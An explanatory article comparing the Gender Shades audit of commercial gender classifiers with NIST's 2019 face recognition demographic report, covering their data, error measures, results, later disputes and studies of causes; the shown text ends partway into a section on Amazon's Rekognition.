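# Gender Shades and NIST's face recognition tests compared as evidence of algorithmic bias

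## What did each study set out to test?

*Gender Shades* and the 2019 report on demographic effects by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both tested whether software that processes photographs of faces makes more errors on some groups of people than on others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research audited three commercial services that guess whether a face is male or female, one of them sold by Microsoft. They tested whether accuracy varied with gender, skin type and the combination of the two, and found the highest error rates on darker-skinned women.

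Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They wanted to measure "demographic differentials", which are differences in error rates between groups, in this case groups defined by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They found them in most of the algorithms. The report is part of a long-running NIST programme, and the two earlier reports in the series covered the general accuracy of the same kinds of software.

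### One photograph, two tasks

Grother and colleagues use "face analysis" for any algorithm that takes in face images and produces some output. The term covers both kinds of software, but they otherwise have less in common than their names suggest. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis that led to the 2018 paper, Buolamwini (2017) had already separated the tasks and noted that people often use "face recognition" loosely for all of them.

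A gender classifier finds the face in an image, such as a woman's passport photograph, and labels it "male" or "female". Its developers set these two classes in advance by training it on many faces that already carry those labels. Some classifiers also give a confidence score, as IBM's service did in the Gender Shades audit, while Microsoft's and Face++'s returned only the label. The task involves one image of one person, and if the software returns an answer, the only possible error is the wrong label. If it labels the woman "male", an advertising screen that picks its advertisements by gender might show her one aimed at men, or a door that admits only women might stay shut.

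A face recognition algorithm needs a second image to compare with her photograph. It too begins by finding the face. A neural network then converts the face into a template, essentially a list of numbers that encode features related to identity. The network's developers trained it on photographs labelled by identity, but usually none of them show this woman, and the software has no built-in information about her or any other particular person. The network makes another template from the second photograph, such as one just taken at a border gate. Another component compares the two templates and computes a similarity score, on a scale that each vendor defines.

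The system turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, a score of 0.86 counts as a match and the gate opens, while a score of 0.74 leaves it closed. The algorithm does not need to output the woman's gender, but her sex, age and race can still affect the score. When the two photographs show different people, the other person's sex, age and race can affect it too. This cannot happen with a gender classifier, because it judges one face at a time.

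The border gate is an example of verification, or one-to-one comparison. The traveller claims an identity, and the system compares one photograph with the photograph linked to that identity. A false negative occurs when two images of the same person score below the threshold. For example, a phone may not unlock for its owner, though a second attempt usually works. A false positive occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold, which would let a stranger unlock the phone. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. Most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so an operator cannot adjust it to correct one group's errors without changing the error rates of all the others.

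Identification, or one-to-many search, starts without a claimed identity. The system compares a photograph with a whole database of enrolled people and returns the closest candidates, often only those at or above a threshold. A false positive puts the wrong person on the list, and an honest visa applicant may be accused of fraud. A false negative misses someone who is in the database, such as a gambler banned from a casino. The gambler gains from that error, so a higher error rate does not always harm the group that has it. Grother and colleagues likewise note that whether a differential is an advantage or a disadvantage depends on the application.

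Some investigators instead set the identification threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. A search for someone who is not in the database still returns a full list, which makes the false positive rate 100% for every group. The outcome then depends on the judgement of the person who reviews the list, which the NIST test did not cover.

### Who supplied the software

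Buolamwini and Gebru chose to test Microsoft and IBM because both had invested heavily in artificial intelligence, held large shares of the market for machine learning services and offered public demonstrations. Google offered no public gender classifier at the time. The researchers also included Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tended to do better on their own populations. They wanted to see whether gender classification showed the same pattern.

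Buolamwini and Gebru queried the three services as a customer would, in April and May 2017. They therefore did not need the companies' cooperation, and they tested products that were on sale. However, they had only the information and controls available to customers. None of the companies described its training data or gave accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks, and none let users adjust the threshold that separated the two labels. The documentation did not make clear whether "male" and "female" referred to biological sex or to gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru called the binary scheme reductionist but had to use it because the services returned only those two labels.

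Developers who volunteer for NIST's programme must submit what it calls "algorithm prototypes" as pre-compiled software libraries, which NIST runs on its own computers. For the 2019 report, it tested algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies and a few universities. When it announced the results, NIST described these developers as a majority of the industry and added that it does not test the finished commercial products that use such algorithms. This arrangement let Grother's team run every algorithm on millions of government photographs and examine the scores at any threshold, which no outside customer could have done. However, a developer may sell something different from what it submitted, and a company can choose not to take part.

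Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and IBM do not appear in the NIST report's list of algorithms. The Los Angeles Times (2019) contrasted Microsoft, which had volunteered its technology, with Amazon, which marketed face-scanning software to police but had not volunteered it. The reason for Amazon's absence was at least partly technical. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*, Craig Watson, who managed NIST's biometrics research group, said that Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with NIST's testing procedures and that the two sides were discussing how to test it in future.

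Two of the three companies in Gender Shades also appear in the NIST report, but with different software. Microsoft submitted two identification algorithms, and Megvii submitted algorithms for both verification and identification. IBM has no results in the report. Gender Shades tested three services in one spring, whereas NIST has continued its verification tests ever since. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported two first-time entrants, Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom, in a later edition of the results.

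### How the two projects are connected

NIST tested gender classifiers three years before Gender Shades appeared. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, Ngan and Grother (2015) ran nine algorithms from six participants on 951,766 photographs from visa applications and police bookings. They measured accuracy on women as the share of women's images labelled female, and accuracy on men in the same way. All nine algorithms were less accurate on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The best, from the Japanese company NEC, was right on 95.6% of the women and 97.5% of the men. The worst, from the Chinese developer Zhuhai-Yisheng, was right on 81.9% and 94.4%.

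The gap between women and men was wider at older ages. Ngan and Grother analysed 243,023 of the visa photographs by age. NEC's best algorithm correctly classified 97.3% of women in their twenties but only 84.1% of those in their seventies, while its accuracy on men hardly changed between those ages. Ngan and Grother did not test any explanation for this and warned that their results did not establish causes.

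NIST ran its 2015 gender classification test under the name Face Recognition Vendor Test, although the report described gender classification as "peripheral" to face recognition. NIST has since split the programme in two, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identity verification, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers tests that process and analyse images.

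Buolamwini and Gebru took Ngan and Grother's 2015 NIST test as their precedent. Both studies reported accuracy overall, for men and for women, and Buolamwini and Gebru also reported it by skin type and by skin type and gender together. Ngan and Grother had used visa applicants' place of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and Buolamwini and Gebru's main criticism was that none of the places was in Africa or the Caribbean. That is correct, although they count 10 places and the NIST report lists 14. One of the 14 is Brazil, which has a large Black population. Buolamwini answered in her thesis that the Brazilians most likely to obtain visas would have been white. This is plausible, but it is an inference about who travels, since the NIST report gives no racial breakdown of those photographs. To fill the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru drew half the countries in the Gender Shades test set from Africa.

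*Gender Shades* also examined the IARPA Janus Benchmark A (IJB-A), a face recognition benchmark that NIST had released. Klare, Klein and colleagues, including Patrick Grother, introduced it in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (2015) and meant it to be geographically diverse. One of the two *Gender Shades* researchers took a single image of each of its 500 public figures and assigned it a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types by its response to sunlight. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. By this count, 398 of the 500 people (79.6%) were lighter-skinned. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% of the collection and darker-skinned women 4.4%, or 22 people.

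A single person judging skin type from photographs will misclassify some faces, particularly near the boundary between types III and IV, but it would take a great many mistakes to undo a ratio of almost four to one. The imbalance matters because developers often quote one overall accuracy figure. An algorithm that failed on a third of the darker-skinned women in IJB-A would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, and a reader of that figure would not notice. This part of Gender Shades bears directly on face recognition, unlike the audit of the three services. It is not evidence against the data in NIST's 2019 test, for which Grother's team used four collections of government photographs.

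Buolamwini and Gebru called for the same kind of analysis of face detection, identification and verification. Grother and colleagues later did much of this for identification and verification, and they name the MIT work among their motives, alongside a Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition and several recent studies of recognition algorithms. They wanted to measure "analogous effects" in face recognition because others had cited the gender classification results as if they already applied to it. The only MIT works they cite are Buolamwini's thesis and a repeat audit that she and Inioluwa Raji published in 2019, not the 2018 paper. NIST had been reporting demographic effects in verification algorithms since 2017, so its interest did not begin with the MIT work. Grother's team did not try to relate errors to skin tone, the variable that had set Gender Shades apart,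 partly because estimating it across millions of photographs would have required another algorithm, which might also have performed differently across demographic groups.

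## How do their data, error measures and results differ?

| | Gender Shades (2018) | NIST demographic report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| People and images | 1,270 people, one portrait each | 8.49 million people, 18.27 million images |
| Source of photographs | Websites of six national parliaments | US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, border crossings |
| Group labels | Perceived gender, and skin type as judged by a dermatologist | Sex, age, and race or country of birth |
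| Error measure | Share of a group's faces given the wrong gender | False positive and false negative rates at a fixed threshold |
| Main result | 20.8% to 34.7% errors on darker-skinned women, at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned men | False positive rates often differ between groups by 10 to over 100 times, false negative rates usually by less than 3 |

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru found few darker-skinned women in the existing collections, so they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). It contains official portraits from the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose for their high share of women. Three annotators, including the two researchers, judged each person's gender from the name, title and appearance. They also estimated skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, but a dermatologist supplied the definitive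 labels. The three services mislabelled these shares of each group in spring 2017, more than a year before the repeat audit of August 2018:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the Gender Shades benchmark but at least 61% of each service's errors. Skin type alone does not explain this, since Face++ was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. The benchmark included no members of Asian parliaments, so it could not show whether Face++, a Chinese service, was more accurate on Chinese faces.

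Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which normally means the share of "female" labels that are correct. Microsoft's figures show that Gender Shades instead measured the share of women whom the service labels correctly. The published percentages imply 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. For groups of these sizes, Microsoft's error rates correspond to about 56, 19, 5 and 0 mistakes. The total is 80 mistakes among 1,270 people, or 6.3%, which matches the published overall rate.

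The "error rate" is therefore the share of each group that the service mislabelled. By the same count, about 506 of the 525 people whom Microsoft labelled female, or 96.4%, were women. This is the actual positive predictive value, and it almost equals the 96.5% that Buolamwini and Gebru list for women as the "true positive rate". They seem to have swapped the names of the two measures. This does not weaken the finding, and the error rates can still be compared with those in NIST's 2015 gender test, which used the same measure.

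With 271 darker-skinned women in the sample, the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points either way for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate and about 6 for IBM's 34.7%. Microsoft's zero errors on 385 lighter-skinned men are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. The gap between the groups is much larger than these margins, but the difference between IBM and Face++ on darker-skinned women is not. The margins are also valid only for a random sample, and members of parliament in formal portraits are not a random sample of the public.

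Differences in image quality could have caused the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The error rates on darker-skinned women hardly changed: 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the services misclassified any of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 of these women, but if Microsoft's true error rate on them had also been 23.8%, the chance of it classifying all 27 correctly would have been below one in a thousand.

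This check rules out differences between countries as the whole explanation, but the same camera and lighting may still have recorded less detail on darker faces. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on darker-skinned South African men, but this doesn't exclude that possibility, because a service that tended to label hard-to-read faces "male" would produce the same result.

### How NIST measured errors

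Grother's team at NIST had far more photographs than Gender Shades but less control over the labels. The photographs came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and none came from social media or video surveillance. All four collections included sex and age, but only the mugshots included race, so the team used country of birth for the others. It limited that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for ethnicity.

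Face recognition needs two error rates, and both depend on the threshold T. In verification they are:

False match rate at T = different-person pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

False non-match rate at T = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

For example, if 3 of every 100,000 pairs of different people score at or above the threshold, the false match rate is 0.00003, or 0.003%. The corresponding rates for identification count searches instead of pairs. A search for someone who is not in the database counts as one false positive if it returns anybody at or above the threshold.

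For their main verification results, Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.00003 on US mugshots of white men. They kept that threshold for everyone, as most real systems do. They used 126 algorithms to compare about 442,000 application photographs with a similar number of photographs of other people, which gave 195 billion pairs. They reported false match rates for pairs of the same sex, age group and country, because an impostor would probably choose the passport of someone similar. Such pairs produced more than ten times as many false matches as random pairs.

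Many academic studies compare false negative rates after setting the same false positive rate for every group. Grother and colleagues object that this requires a different threshold for each group and hides any difference in false positive rates.

### What NIST found in 2019

In NIST's tests, false positive rates differed between groups much more than false negative rates did. In verification, false match rates were generally highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. One algorithm, from Imperial College London, had a false match rate of 0.000046 for Polish pairs of the same sex and 0.0024 for Vietnamese pairs, about fifty times as high. For a cluster of algorithms, the rate for West African women was about 0.003, a hundred times the rate that the threshold was set to give for white men. Most algorithms also falsely matched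 women two to five times as often as men, and had higher false match rates for children and old people. In the mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people.

These differences appeared even in well-lit, posed photographs, and NIST later called them "massive even in cooperative images". Several algorithms from Chinese developers, including Yitu and Megvii, however, had low false match rates on East Asian faces, and Yitu's also had smaller differences for West Africans. Training data may be the reason, but Grother's team did not test this. Algorithms from Deepglint and SenseTime, which are also Chinese, still had elevated rates for East Asians. The few algorithms from South Asian developers showed no comparable advantage on South Asian faces.

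False negatives followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, the rates were lowest for Black people and highest for Asian people and American Indians. An algorithm that generally gives higher scores to pairs of Black faces would produce fewer false negatives and more false positives for Black people, because more pairs would pass the threshold, whether or not they showed the same person. Grother and colleagues caution that the low false negative rate might instead reflect the time between photographs, because ageing makes people harder to match.

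In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates. Image quality probably explains the reversal, since police photographers follow standards written for both dark and light skin, while border officers work quickly in poor conditions. Whether an algorithm is "less accurate" on Black people can therefore depend on the type of error and the photographs.

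For identification, Grother's team tested false positives on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Many algorithms had higher rates for Black women, but some from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks had differences too small to detect. On many measures, NEC's was the most accurate algorithm NIST had tested. Large differences are therefore avoidable, at least in that setting. The result comes only from identification tests on US mugshots, so it does not extend to verification or to the 24 countries.

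### A hundredfold ratio and a small gap

Suppose an algorithm falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of photos of different people in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another. The second group's false match rate is 100 times the first's, which makes the disparity look large. The same disparity looks small when it is expressed as a difference of 0.099 percentage points, or as correct rejection rates of 99.999% and 99.9%.

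The Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade association for security companies, prefers the absolute figures. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, Parker argued on SIA's behalf in 2020 that large ratios can conceal low error rates. Parker's example was an algorithm in the NIST report that falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but at a rate of only 0.1%. This is a fair point about a border gate where few people try to use someone else's passport, but even there the ratio matters for security. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase in false matches to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

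The small absolute gap grows when a system searches a database. Parker suggested that small databases, such as one holding the 250 passengers on a flight, limit false positives. If a search makes N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N. For a stranger compared with 250 people from the same group, this gives 0.25% at the lower rate in the example above and 22% at the higher one. With 10,000 people, the chances are about 10% and almost 100%. A mixed database would produce fewer errors. NIST warns on its *FRTE Demographics* page that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. For those that do, it confirms that searching magnifies the differences when the affected group is present.

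Researchers have proposed fairness scores based on each view. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested two of them on the error rates of 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 report. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, uses absolute gaps, and NIST's Inequity Rate uses ratios:

Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − [α × largest gap in false match rates + (1 − α) × largest gap in false non-match rates]

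Inequity Rate = (highest ÷ lowest false match rate)^α × (highest ÷ lowest false non-match rate)^(1 − α)

The weight α expresses how much false matches matter compared with false non-matches. Suppose it is 0.5 and the two groups in the example have false non-match rates of 1% and 2%. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate is then 0.9945, where 1 means perfectly fair. Removing the hundredfold difference in false matches would raise it only to 0.995. The Inequity Rate is about 14, where 1 means equal, and the same change would reduce it to 1.4. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate thus changes little in response to a difference that could matter greatly in a search. The Inequity Rate has no upper limit and is undefined if one group has no errors. Howard and colleagues found both scores hard to interpret and proposed one based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. NIST now publishes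 a Gini coefficient for each algorithm alongside the ratios.

The error rates in the two studies also have different baselines. A coin toss would mislabel half the women in Gender Shades, so an error rate of 34.7% means that IBM's service did only moderately better than chance on darker-skinned women. A false match rate of 0.1% means that an algorithm wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different people, nearly all of whom look nothing like each other. The two percentages therefore don't show that face recognition was hundreds of times fairer or more accurate than gender classification.

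### The Somali records

Parker also questioned the data. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis but only 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, which suggested to Parker that something other than ethnicity was involved, perhaps labelling errors. The Security Industry Association (SIA) later went further in the July 2026 version of its *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, attributing much of the difference that NIST reported to fraudulent Somali data. If one person applied for visas under two names, the records would list two people, and an algorithm that correctly matched the photographs would appear to make a false match.

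Some of the data may have been mislabelled, but Grother and colleagues had already considered this in 2019 and rejected it as the explanation for the high rates. The rates stayed high when they compared Somalis with Ethiopians, and one person would be unlikely to have false identities in both countries. The average similarity score for Somali pairs was also very high with every algorithm, whereas a limited number of duplicate identities would add some very high scores but not raise the average much.

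The sample size also suggests that fraud did not create most of the Somali false matches. The figure for men came from 1,733,116 comparisons involving 2,632 images of 1,974 men, with different men on each side of the comparison. If every man on one side had a second identity on the other, roughly 1,800 comparisons would be wrongly labelled, or 0.1% of the total. The Imperial College algorithm falsely matched about 0.7%, or nearly 12,000. For fraud to explain all of these, the men would have needed six or seven extra identities each. Fraud may still have inflated the Somali rate, which is unusually high even for East Africa.

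The main finding also holds without the data from Somalia. The hundredfold difference for West African women came from Ghana, Liberia and Nigeria, the fiftyfold difference was for Vietnamese faces, and the mugshot results used no visa records.

### NIST's results in 2025 and 2026

SIA adds that NIST has now excluded the Somali data from its continuing tests. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) presented results for 22 countries in June 2026, and neither Somalia nor Ethiopia is among them. A large difference remains without them. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 1,600 pairs of Vietnamese men and 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men. The Ghanaian rate is about 15 times the Polish one.

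NIST now publishes false match rates for 50 groups, which combine two sexes, five age ranges and five regions of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.003% and lists the ratio between the worst and best groups' rates. According to the Security Industry Association (SIA), the top 100 algorithms in the June 2026 results were all at least 97.2% accurate on the worst group, West African women aged 65 to 99. NIST's page describes a 50-group breakdown only for false matches, so SIA's figure appears to mean a false match rate of up to 2.8%, which would be more than 900 times the overall rate. The Somali records cannot affect this group's result.

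SIA also points to NIST's mugshot results, in which nearly all of the top 100 algorithms were less accurate for white men than for Black men, Black women or white women. Accuracy here is the share of same-person pairs that an algorithm accepts at a set false match rate. If SIA set the same false match rate for each group, as its example chart suggests, it used the method that Grother's team criticised in 2019. The figures may well show that white men have slightly more false negatives, but they cannot show that false positives are equal across groups.

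Identification algorithms still vary widely in how much their false positive rates differ between groups. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, one algorithm has a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate is more than 3 times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so East Asian women had more than three times as many chances of a false match within their own group. A rough adjustment for this reduces the ratio to about 60.

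## Do errors in gender classification predict errors in face recognition?

Neither Gender Shades nor NIST's 2019 report can answer this question, because neither ran both tasks on the same photographs. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has only one portrait per person, so researchers cannot use it to measure how often an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person. It has pairs of different people, but only about 36,600 among the darker-skinned women. At a false match rate of 0.003%, these would produce about one false match. The NIST team tested no gender classifiers in 2019.

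Two later experiments tested gender classification and face recognition on the same images. The images came from MORPH, a research collection of mugshots that includes repeat photographs of the same people. The version used has about 127,000 images of 26,400 people, grouped as African American women, African American men, white women and white men.

### Pairs of different people

Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, ran three gender classifiers on these images: Microsoft's, Amazon's and an open-source one that they trained themselves. All three were least accurate on African American women and most accurate on white men:

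| Gender classifier | African American women | African American men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96.3% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Amazon | 92.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Open-source | 82.8% | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.3% |

The classifiers often failed on different photographs. Microsoft's failed on 930 photographs of African American women, but all three failed on only 540 of those. A gender error therefore depends on both the photograph and the classifier.

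Qiu and colleagues then compared the photographs within each group, using two face recognition algorithms: the open-source ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product. They sorted the pairs of different people by whether the gender classifier had mislabelled neither photograph, one or both. If misclassified faces were also easier to confuse with other people's, pairs that included them would have higher similarity scores. With Microsoft's classifier and ArcFace, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average scores differed from each group's overall average by these amounts:

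| Group | Neither mislabelled | One mislabelled | Both mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.016 |
| African American men | 0.000 | −0.002 | +0.049 |
| White women | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.012 |
| White men | 0.000 | −0.006 | +0.016 |

In 22 of the 24 combinations of classifier, recognition algorithm and group, scores fell when the classifier had mislabelled one photograph. In 20, they rose when it had mislabelled both. A likely reason is that two women look less alike if only one has features that the classifier associates with men, and more alike if both do.

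Pairs in which both photographs are mislabelled are rare. If a classifier mislabels a share e of a group's photographs, about 2e(1 − e) of the pairs contain one mislabelled photograph and e² contain two. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 3.7% of the photographs of African American women, so 7.2% of pairs contained one mislabelled photograph and 0.14% contained two. Each mislabelled photograph was therefore compared with about 26 correctly labelled ones for every other mislabelled one, and its average score against other women was slightly lower than normal.

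However, false matches come from the few pairs with unusually high scores, and these can become more common even while the average score falls. Gbekevi, Achu and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy*, therefore counted false matches directly. They used the same photographs and kinds of classifier, with ArcFace and a newer commercial algorithm. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of white men, and used that threshold for everyone.

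In both groups of women, pairs with one misclassified photograph had a lower false match rate than the group as a whole. Among African American men, the rate for such pairs was slightly higher, at about 0.05% compared with 0.04%, even though Qiu and colleagues found that their average scores were slightly lower. When both photographs were misclassified, the rate was up to 0.54% for these men but generally rose only a little for women. At most 0.04% of the African American men's pairs had two misclassified photographs, so even at the highest rate these pairs would account for only about half a percent of the group's false matches. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 41 photographs of white men, too few for a firm result.

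Gbekevi and colleagues also tested whether a recognition algorithm tends to confuse a woman with men if a classifier has labelled her male. For each misclassified photograph, they found the highest similarity score against a different person of each gender. For African American women, these scores averaged 0.799 against other women and 0.782 against men, so the closest lookalikes were still mostly women. White women scored slightly higher against men (0.772) than against other women (0.765). But MORPH has more than three times as many photographs of white men as of white women, so a white woman's photograph had more chances of a high score against a man.

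The researchers concluded that gender classification errors do not cause recognition errors. Their results support this for false matches in posed mugshots, at least with the software of the time, but they did not measure false non-matches.

### Pairs of the same person

Qiu and colleagues' results for photographs of the same person were less reassuring. People with at least one photograph mislabelled by the gender classifier had lower average same-person scores than people whose photographs were all labelled correctly. This was true in all 24 combinations. With Microsoft's classifier and ArcFace, the difference ranged from 0.008 for white women to 0.038 for white men. Lower scores should mean more false non-matches, but Qiu and colleagues did not report the rates.

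The result may have another explanation, because the comparison was between people rather than individual photographs. Someone with twenty photographs is more likely to have at least one gender error than someone with two. Twenty photographs may also span more years, and ageing lowers same-person scores. The comparison did not adjust for this. It also included pairs in which the classifier had labelled both photographs correctly, if it had mislabelled another photograph of the same person. The result is consistent with a link between gender errors and false non-matches but doesn't establish one.

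### Photographs and groups

A group can have higher error rates in both gender classification and face recognition even if gender errors don't help predict which of its photographs will be falsely matched. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of the photographs of group A and 1% of those of group B. A recognition algorithm falsely matches 0.1% of pairs in group A and 0.01% in group B, regardless of how the classifier labelled the photographs. Group A has higher rates of both errors, but within each group, a mislabelled photograph is no more likely than any other to produce a false match.

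The results for women in MORPH are similar. Women had more gender classification errors than men and also higher false match rates, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame. But a gender classification error on one woman's photograph made a false match slightly less likely.

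False non-matches follow a different group pattern. The review found more of them among women than men in MORPH, but Grother and colleagues had found too many exceptions in NIST's tests to generalise about sex. At a fixed threshold, studies have generally found more false matches but fewer false non-matches among African Americans than among white people, and NIST found the same in mugshots. Classifiers make more gender errors on African Americans, so anyone who used those errors to predict false non-matches would wrongly expect more of them among African Americans.

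Gender Shades would also have predicted some of the false match results poorly. Face++ had no gap in gender classification errors between darker- and lighter-skinned men, but the Innovatrics algorithm in NIST's 2026 results had a much higher false match rate for Ghanaian men than for Polish men. The Gender Shades benchmark and the MORPH experiments had no group for East Asians or American Indians, and neither MORPH experiment tested whether a company with an inaccurate gender classifier also sells inaccurate recognition software.

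### What might cause the errors

Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin might be correlated with "facial geometries or gender display norms" that were less common in the training data. They did not claim that dark skin by itself caused the gender errors.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM tested how skin type affects gender classification. They collected 1,204 portraits from the six parliaments used in *Gender Shades* and digitally lightened the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women. IBM's classifier then correctly labelled 5 or 9 women it had previously labelled male, depending on the lightening method. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with one method and 2 with the other. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

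This is somewhat too strong. IBM's classifier had mislabelled about 37 of the 212 women, so the more realistic of the two methods corrected roughly a quarter of the errors. *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) found much the same with an open-source classifier but called the results "initial evidence". Some altered portraits looked unrealistic, and the method did not separate skin colour from lighting. Lightening a photograph cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record, so poor exposure of darker skin remains a possible cause.

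The IBM team next examined hair and found that the classifier correctly identified the gender of 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair, which was more common among the darker-skinned women in the collection. Hair length cannot explain the whole gap, because the classifier was right on 90% of lighter-skinned women with short hair. The gap also remained when the researchers ran other classifiers on faces with the hair cropped out.

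In a further analysis of a simpler classifier trained on celebrity photographs, the researchers found that lips, eyes and cheeks were often enough to produce the label "female". Makeup may be part of the reason. They suggested that differences in facial structure between ethnic groups caused the remaining errors, but they did not test whether changing these features would change the labels.

The NIST team chose not to investigate causes in 2019, but other researchers have tested several explanations for differences in face recognition:

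- **Skin tone:** Krishnapriya and colleagues, whose work the 2023 review describes, compared pairs of African American men with very high similarity scores to pairs with ordinary scores. The range of skin tones was about the same in both, so darker skin did not appear to cause false matches. Few of these men had light skin, however, so the experiment cannot show much about differences between Black and white people.
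- **Brightness:** *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found more false matches when both faces were very dark or very bright in the photographs. African Americans' faces were darker in the photographs on average, so better lighting might reduce the difference between groups.
- **Training data:** Albiero and colleagues, also covered in the review, trained algorithms on equal numbers of women and men. This did not remove the gap between the sexes.
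- **Hairstyle:** Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, removed photographs of people with bald heads or facial hair. They then paired women's and men's photographs in which hair covered nearly the same area. Among African Americans, the gap between women's and men's different-person scores with ArcFace fell from 0.51 to 0.13 standard deviations.

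Bhatta and colleagues argue that beards and baldness make men look less like one another, which lowers the similarity scores for pairs of different men. The effect was weaker for white people in MORPH, where the gap fell only from 0.25 to 0.19, but in a second collection of white faces it fell from 0.22 to 0.06. The gap in same-person scores almost disappeared with ArcFace, though the balanced sets contained few same-person pairs. These results concern differences between women and men, not between racial groups. The practical problem also remains, since a border gate has to recognise people whether or not they have beards.

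Hair and lighting could affect both tasks. Qiu and colleagues noticed unusual hair length and exposure in example photographs that all three gender classifiers had mislabelled. But the same feature can have opposite effects on the two tasks. Short hair, for example, may lead a classifier to label a woman male while leaving more of her face visible for a recognition algorithm to compare.

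## How have commentators combined or contrasted the two studies?

### The dispute over Amazon

Inioluwa Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades audit on 21 August 2018. By then all three original companies had released new versions of their services, which did much better on the same photographs. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Each service still made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that some of the improvement might be specific to this benchmark, because the Gender Shades paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild it.

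They also tested two companies for the first time: Kairos, which had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition service to police. Kairos mislabelled 22.5% of the darker-skinned women and Amazon 31.37%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

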